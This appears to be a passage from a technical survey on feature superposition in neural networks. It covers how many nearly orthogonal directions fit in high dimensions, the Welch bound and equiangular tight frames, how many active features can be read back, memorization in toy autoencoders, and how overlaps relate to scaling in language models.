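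The best arrangement can still be the solution to a sphere problem when the loss is cross-entropy. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* studies classifiers whose vectors all have length 1 and whose outputs are divided by a small number, the temperature, before they become probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, the best arrangement puts each class's vector as far as possible from the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region that contains them). An image classifier with 100 classes and ten dimensions came close to this optimum at low temperatures. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, often had neighbouring vectors, and forcing a different assignment of classes to vectors made the model worse.

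### Data points in place of features

All the models described so far learned from large or unlimited data sets. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the ReLU autoencoder on a fixed set of T examples, each rescaled to length 1. The data had 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, and the autoencoder had two hidden dimensions.

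With few examples, the hidden points of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, while the columns of W formed no clear pattern. With many examples, five features formed a pentagon and the model mostly ignored the other 9,995. Between these extremes, the results were messy, and the error on new data rose before it fell again.

The theory of on-off features explains why the examples take over. An example has about ten active features on average, and only about one pair of examples in a hundred shares any of them. Each example therefore behaves like a single feature that is either fully on or off, and exactly one is on at a time. If no two examples share a feature, the model can set

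W = Σ_i h_i X_iᵀ

where X_i is example i and h_i is its hidden point. When the input is X_i, the features of another example X_j receive h_i · h_j times their values in X_j, so interference depends on the angle between the two hidden points. As with on-off features in a plane, a negative bias can remove this interference exactly if the points are far enough from the origin. The squared distance is 1.4 for five examples and 46 for thirty.

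Here the examples repel each other. Henighan and colleagues trained their models with weight decay, which favours the Tammes solution, as it does for on-off features. The Tammes problem therefore describes these polygons better than it describes most arrangements of features. In a plane, the Thomson problem has the same solution, so the polygons are not evidence for one problem over the other.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the three regimes and tested what ends memorization. Changing the strength of weight decay did not move the transition. Models with two hidden dimensions switched from storing examples to storing features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set, and this held at several sparsities. Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000. The hidden space then held four ordinary features, with the repeated example in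 the place of the fifth.

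## Many dimensions: how many directions fit and how many can be read back

Most of the shapes discussed so far fill two or three dimensions, but the hidden layers of language models have hundreds or thousands. Mathematicians rarely know the best arrangement of a given number of points in spaces that large. Finding the best one also matters less there, because far more nearly orthogonal directions fit than a model is likely to need. The number of features a model can read back when several are active at once is a tighter limit.

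### Exponential room

The number of directions that fit in m dimensions depends on t, the largest overlap allowed between any two of them. If t is negative, the number has a maximum that doesn't depend on m. The overlaps among n directions average at least −1/(n − 1), so t = −0.1 allows at most 11 directions in any space. If t is zero, up to 2m directions fit. For any fixed positive t, the number grows exponentially with m.

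To see why, add directions one at a time and draw a cap around each, with an angular radius θ whose cosine is t. Any point outside all the caps can be the next direction, so the process stops only when the caps cover the sphere. If each cap covers a fraction s of the sphere, at least 1/s directions fit, and for large m

1/s ≈ √(2πm) · t / (1 − t²)^((m−1)/2)

*Exponential decay of intersection volume* (2021) attributes this observation to Chabauty, Shannon and Wyner. For m = 1,000, it gives:

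| Largest overlap | Smallest angle | Directions that fit, at least | Extra dimensions that double the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 1,200 | 138 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | 10¹⁰ | 34 |
| 0.3 | 72.5° | 7 × 10²¹ | 15 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 10⁶⁴ | 5 |

The bound can be weak. At an overlap of 0.1, it guarantees fewer directions than the 2,000 of the cross-polytope, which have no positive overlaps.

Upper bounds also grow exponentially, but faster. For an overlap of ½, the lower bound grows by a factor of 1.155 per dimension, while a 1978 upper bound by Kabatiansky and Levenshtein, stated as a formula in *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes* (2012), allows a factor of up to 1.321. This was the best general upper bound for decades, until OpenAI improved it in 2026 in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The main idea, which *Comments on the recent improvements of the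 MRRW bounds* (2026) explains for the related problem of binary codes, is to pack whole subspaces instead of single vectors. The true growth rate is still unknown, but even the lower bound allows more directions than neural networks need.

### The smallest possible overlaps

The Welch bound gives a lower limit on the coherence, the largest absolute overlap, of n directions in m dimensions. The largest squared overlap can't be below the average, and tight frames have the lowest possible average. This gives

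coherence ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.030, or an angle of 88.3 degrees.

Directions reach the bound only if they form an equiangular tight frame, which is a tight frame in which every overlap has the same absolute value. Such frames are rare, and Liu and colleagues note that they can have at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors. Unless n is m + 1 or 2m, the reciprocal of the coherence must also be an odd whole number, a known condition that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use in one of their proofs. For 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, that reciprocal would be 33.3, so no set of that size reaches the bound exactly.

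Random directions come close to the minimum on average. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a standard argument using vectors in m dimensions whose coordinates are each 1/√m or −1/√m at random. The overlap of two such vectors is an average of m random signs, and its absolute value exceeds μ with probability at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). Summed over all pairs of n vectors, the chance that any overlap exceeds μ in absolute value is at most n² exp(−mμ²/2). For 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions and μ = 0.2, this bound is 21 percent.

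The largest overlap in such a set is typically about 0.18, six times the Welch bound. But the root-mean-square overlap is 1/√1000, or 0.032, slightly above the lowest possible value, 0.030.

### When several features are active

Small overlaps can add up. Suppose that each feature is either on or off and has a direction of length 1. The readout of a feature that is off is then the sum of its overlaps with the features that are on. If five features are on and each has an overlap of 0.2 with a sixth that is off, the sixth has a readout of 1, as if it were on. We therefore can't infer how many features a model can use from the ten billion directions that fit at an overlap of 0.2.

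With random directions, the overlaps mostly cancel, and the sum of k overlaps in m dimensions is typically about √(k/m) in size. Suppose there are 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, and a feature counts as on if its readout exceeds ½. With 10 active features, about one input in 350 produces at least one error. With 20, each input produces about two errors on average, and with 100, more than 500.

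Ivanitskiy and colleagues' exact condition for telling which features are on, described earlier for one and two active features, covers the worst case with at most k active features, for any k. For a feature of length 1, let P_k be the sum of its k largest positive overlaps and N_k the sum of the absolute values of its k most negative overlaps.

If the feature is off, its readout can be as high as P_k. If it is on, only k − 1 others can be active, so its readout can be as low as 1 − N_{k−1}. A bias can separate the two cases if and only if

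P_k + N_{k−1} < 1

A set of directions works for every input with up to k active features if this condition holds for each feature. Setting each bias to −P_k is then enough, because it cancels the worst interference an inactive feature can receive.

Negative overlaps don't matter when k = 1, which is why opposite directions looked ideal when only one feature was active at a time. For larger k, they matter almost as much as positive overlaps. The m + 1 features of a regular simplex have no positive overlaps, and each negative overlap is only 1/m in size, so any m active features can be recovered. The cross-polytope has no positive overlaps either, but it can't guarantee the recovery of even two active features, because they may point in opposite directions.

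Ivanitskiy and colleagues bound the effect of the signs by comparing the true threshold with a simpler one that ignores them. The simpler threshold is the largest k for which every feature's k − 1 largest absolute overlaps add up to less than 1. The true threshold is at most this number and at least half of it, rounded down. The regular simplex reaches the upper bound. Equiangular tight frames with more than m + 1 vectors reach the lower bound, because at least one of their vectors has enough overlaps of each sign for both kinds of error to occur.

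### Fifty features in twenty-five dimensions

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with an equiangular tight frame of 50 features in 25 dimensions. The Welch bound is √(25/(25 × 49)) = 1/7, so every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, the readout is at most 3/7 for an inactive feature and at least 5/7 for an active one, so a bias of −4/7 separates them and any three active features can be recovered. With four, both limits are 4/7, so no bias separates them for every input.

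Their illustration nevertheless shows it recovering six, with a bias of −6/7 that keeps every inactive output at zero when six features are active. An active feature has a positive output only if at least three of its five overlaps with the other active features are positive, which happens to be true of all six in the illustration.

The same 50 features also fit in 25 dimensions as 25 antipodal pairs. That arrangement is the cross-polytope, so it solves the Thomson problem for 50 charges in 25 dimensions, and its ReLU energy is zero. In the worst case it is clearly inferior to the frame, since it can fail with two active features. On random inputs, the comparison depends on how many are active:

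| Active features | Antipodal pairs fail on | Equiangular tight frame fails on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% of inputs | none |
| 3 | 6% | none |
| 4 | 12% | about half |

The last entry for the frame is an estimate that assumes the signs of its overlaps are random. A pair fails only when both partners are active at once, so the error rate for pairs rises slowly.

In larger spaces with sparser inputs, spreading the feature directions out works much better than placing them in antipodal pairs. With 2,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and 20 features active at once, antipodal pairs fail on about 9 percent of inputs. A tight frame with overlaps of roughly equal size should fail on less than 0.1 percent.

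### Worst-case and typical inputs

For an equiangular tight frame with many more features (n) than dimensions (m), the coherence is close to 1/√m, so any set of up to about √m/2 active features can be recovered. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and all overlaps near the Welch bound, this threshold would be 17. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the threshold for Gaussian random directions is at least of order √(m/log n) and at most of order √m. The theorem's constants are loose. Estimating the largest overlaps directly gives a threshold of only 3 or 4 for 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions.

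Typical inputs are easier. If each feature is on independently with probability p, a tight frame with length 1 and coherence μ recovers all the active features with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the average number active, pn, is at most

m · [1/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6]

If μ is small enough to ignore, this limit grows as m/log n. For 10,000 features, 1,000 dimensions and an error rate of 1 percent, the first term gives 8.6 active features, while a direct estimate gives about 11. But when μ is 0.18, the second term exceeds the first, so the theorem guarantees nothing for random directions in this example, and its rate of growth is more useful than its constants.

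Here the bias subtracts the average interference and places the cutoff halfway between the values for off and on. If the directions of a tight frame sum to zero, each bias is −½ + p. A bias that cancelled the worst possible interference would have to be more negative, and it would also suppress features that are on.

### What a better readout could do

The toy autoencoder stores and reads each feature along the same direction. Garg and colleagues allow any linear readout and ask how many dimensions are needed to keep every output within ε of its correct value whenever at most k features are active.

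If feature directions are chosen at random, a width of order k² log n is enough to read back k active features out of n. When every overlap between directions is below ε/k, the k active features cause a total error of at most ε. Random directions can keep overlaps that small at a width proportional to (log n)/(ε/k)², which equals k² log n/ε².

Any linear readout also provably needs a width m of at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k). Let M be the matrix whose entry M_ij is the response of readout i to feature j. Its rank is at most m, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If m is too small, every group of about n/(4k) features therefore contains a pair with a response above ε/k in absolute value.

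Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then shows that there are enough of these pairs that some readout responds this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so activating the corresponding k features together produces an error larger than ε.

Adding a ReLU and a bias doesn't change this lower bound when the task is to tell which on-off features are active. If the ReLU output is positive on exactly the right inputs, the linear readout inside it already separates those inputs from the rest at some threshold. The ReLU largely determined the best shape in two or three dimensions, but in many dimensions it affects at most the constants.

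Sparse optimization can recover the features from a much smaller width. It chooses the feature vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed hidden point. With suitable directions, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover every input with k active features exactly. For a million features and 100 active ones, k² log n is about 138,000 and k log(n/k) is about 920, leaving out constant factors. The next layer of a network cannot solve this problem in one step, though several layers might approximate the solution.

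The k² also comes from requiring one readout to work for every combination of active features. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) considers random directions and a set of k active features chosen independently of them. A width of order k log n is then enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability. With 10 of 10,000 features active, errors below ½ and a 1 percent failure probability, the formula gives 1,160 dimensions. So a linear readout can match the growth rate of sparse optimization if it is allowed to fail on rare combinations.

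Garg and colleagues also show that feature directions need not be spread out. They add the same long vector u to each of a set of nearly orthogonal vectors c_i to get the stored directions. For the readouts, they instead add a different long vector v to each c_i, with v nearly orthogonal to u and to all the c_i. The stored directions then nearly align with one another, and the readouts do too, but readout i's response to feature j is still only about c_i · c_j. This requires long vectors. If the stored vectors and the readouts have lengths close to 1 and the allowed error is small, different features must again be nearly orthogonal.

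In the Thomson problem, a single set of points determines all the forces. Similarly, the toy autoencoder uses W both to store and to read features, so crowded directions necessarily interfere. A language model can read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it, so measuring the stored directions alone may not show how much they interfere in use.

### Overlaps in language models

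Liu and colleagues connected overlaps to the well-known finding that the loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size. They trained versions of the toy autoencoder with 8 to 1,024 hidden dimensions (m) on 10,240 features that occurred with different frequencies. To produce strong superposition, they changed the training rule to push every feature's length towards 1. The loss then fell approximately as 1/m for all three frequency distributions they tried, with fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01.

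They attribute this to geometry. When many vectors share m dimensions, their squared overlaps are typically about 1/m, and the loss is a sum of squared overlaps. When superposition was weak, the loss instead depended on how often the dropped features occurred, and it followed a power law only if the frequencies did. Under strong superposition, very uneven frequencies made the loss fall faster than 1/m.

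Liu and colleagues then examined the four families of language models mentioned at the start, which have about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The final matrix of a language model has one vector for each token, and the average squared overlap of these vectors roughly followed 1/m, though the data were noisy and the team didn't fit a line to them. After allowing for a constant that depends on the model family and the test data, they found that the loss fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

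The agreement is good, but wider models usually have more layers too. Liu and colleagues suggest that the part of the loss due to depth may shrink at a similar rate, so the exponent alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from smaller overlaps.

Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so finding that value in a trained network doesn't show that training found a good arrangement. For 50,000 tokens in 4,000 dimensions, the lowest possible average is 0.00023, only slightly below the random value of 0.00025. The toy models provide better evidence, because the overlaps between features with lengths above 1 usually varied much less in size than those between random vectors, at least when the features had similar frequencies. This is a step towards an equiangular tight frame, in which all overlaps are the same size.

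### Closeness to the minimum as evidence

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examine what closeness to the minimum can show. For a given set of directions, they find the linear readouts with the least average squared interference, scaled so that each feature reads its own value correctly. They then divide that interference by the Welch minimum (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The ratio is

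R = m/(n(n − m)) · (Σ 1/ℓ_i − n)

where ℓ_i is the leverage score of feature i, introduced earlier. These scores add up to m, so R is 1 exactly when they are all equal. R therefore measures how evenly the features share the dimensions, and nothing else about their arrangement.

A set of directions can reach the minimum, R = 1, even when its features can't be read back separately. Several copies of the same m orthogonal directions have equal leverage scores, which gives R = 1, but no readout can distinguish features that share a direction. Random directions also come very close to the minimum. In the seven random sets that Borobia and colleagues generated, R was between 1.0000 and 1.0005.

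They compared these with 16 weight matrices from a language model and 24 matrices from sparse autoencoders, networks that other researchers had trained to break a model's hidden activity into many rarely active features. All 40 had a higher R than random directions of the same number and dimension, ranging from 1.0055 to 1.2018. By a worst-case measure, 4 to 40 fewer active features than with random directions were also enough to make some feature unrecoverable by any linear readout with a threshold.

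The unevenness seems to reflect something the model learned rather than an effect of fitting a sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized copy of one of the models had values between 1.0038 and 1.0065, lower than those for the trained model at all ten layers compared. However, this control covers only one model, and a sparse autoencoder's directions are only estimates of the features the model uses. Some of those directions may never be active.

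Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks and found that the loss function made a much larger difference. With an L² loss, R was between 19 and 32, and the features could be read reliably only when one was active at a time. With an L⁴ loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily, R was 1.0002, and the number of features that could be active together and still be read rose from about 4.5 to 10.5 as the networks became wider. Over the same range, the advantage of trained directions over untrained ones shrank from 42 to 18 percent. Counting the recoverable features can reveal such an advantage, which an average overlap close to the minimum does not show.

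### Features that are not single directions

All these results treat a feature as one number stored along one direction. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite recent work showing that some meaningful features in language models have a more complicated geometry. The circle of months described earlier, for example, spans a plane, so no single point on a sphere can represent it.

Replacing the plane with twelve points, one for each month, would give a misleading energy. Neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart, and at length 1 with no bias, the twelve directions have a ReLU energy of 24 dropped-feature units, compared with only 12 for dropping all twelve. The circle therefore scores worse in the sphere problem than storing nothing, because the closeness that records which months are near each other counts as interference.

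One could extend the packing problem by replacing directions with planes or larger subspaces and keeping them at wide angles to each other. This would describe how unrelated groups of features avoid interfering, but not the shape inside each subspace, such as the circle formed by the months. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that sparse coding, which describes activity as a combination of a few directions, can still help find these higher-dimensional features or the local structure of a curved one.
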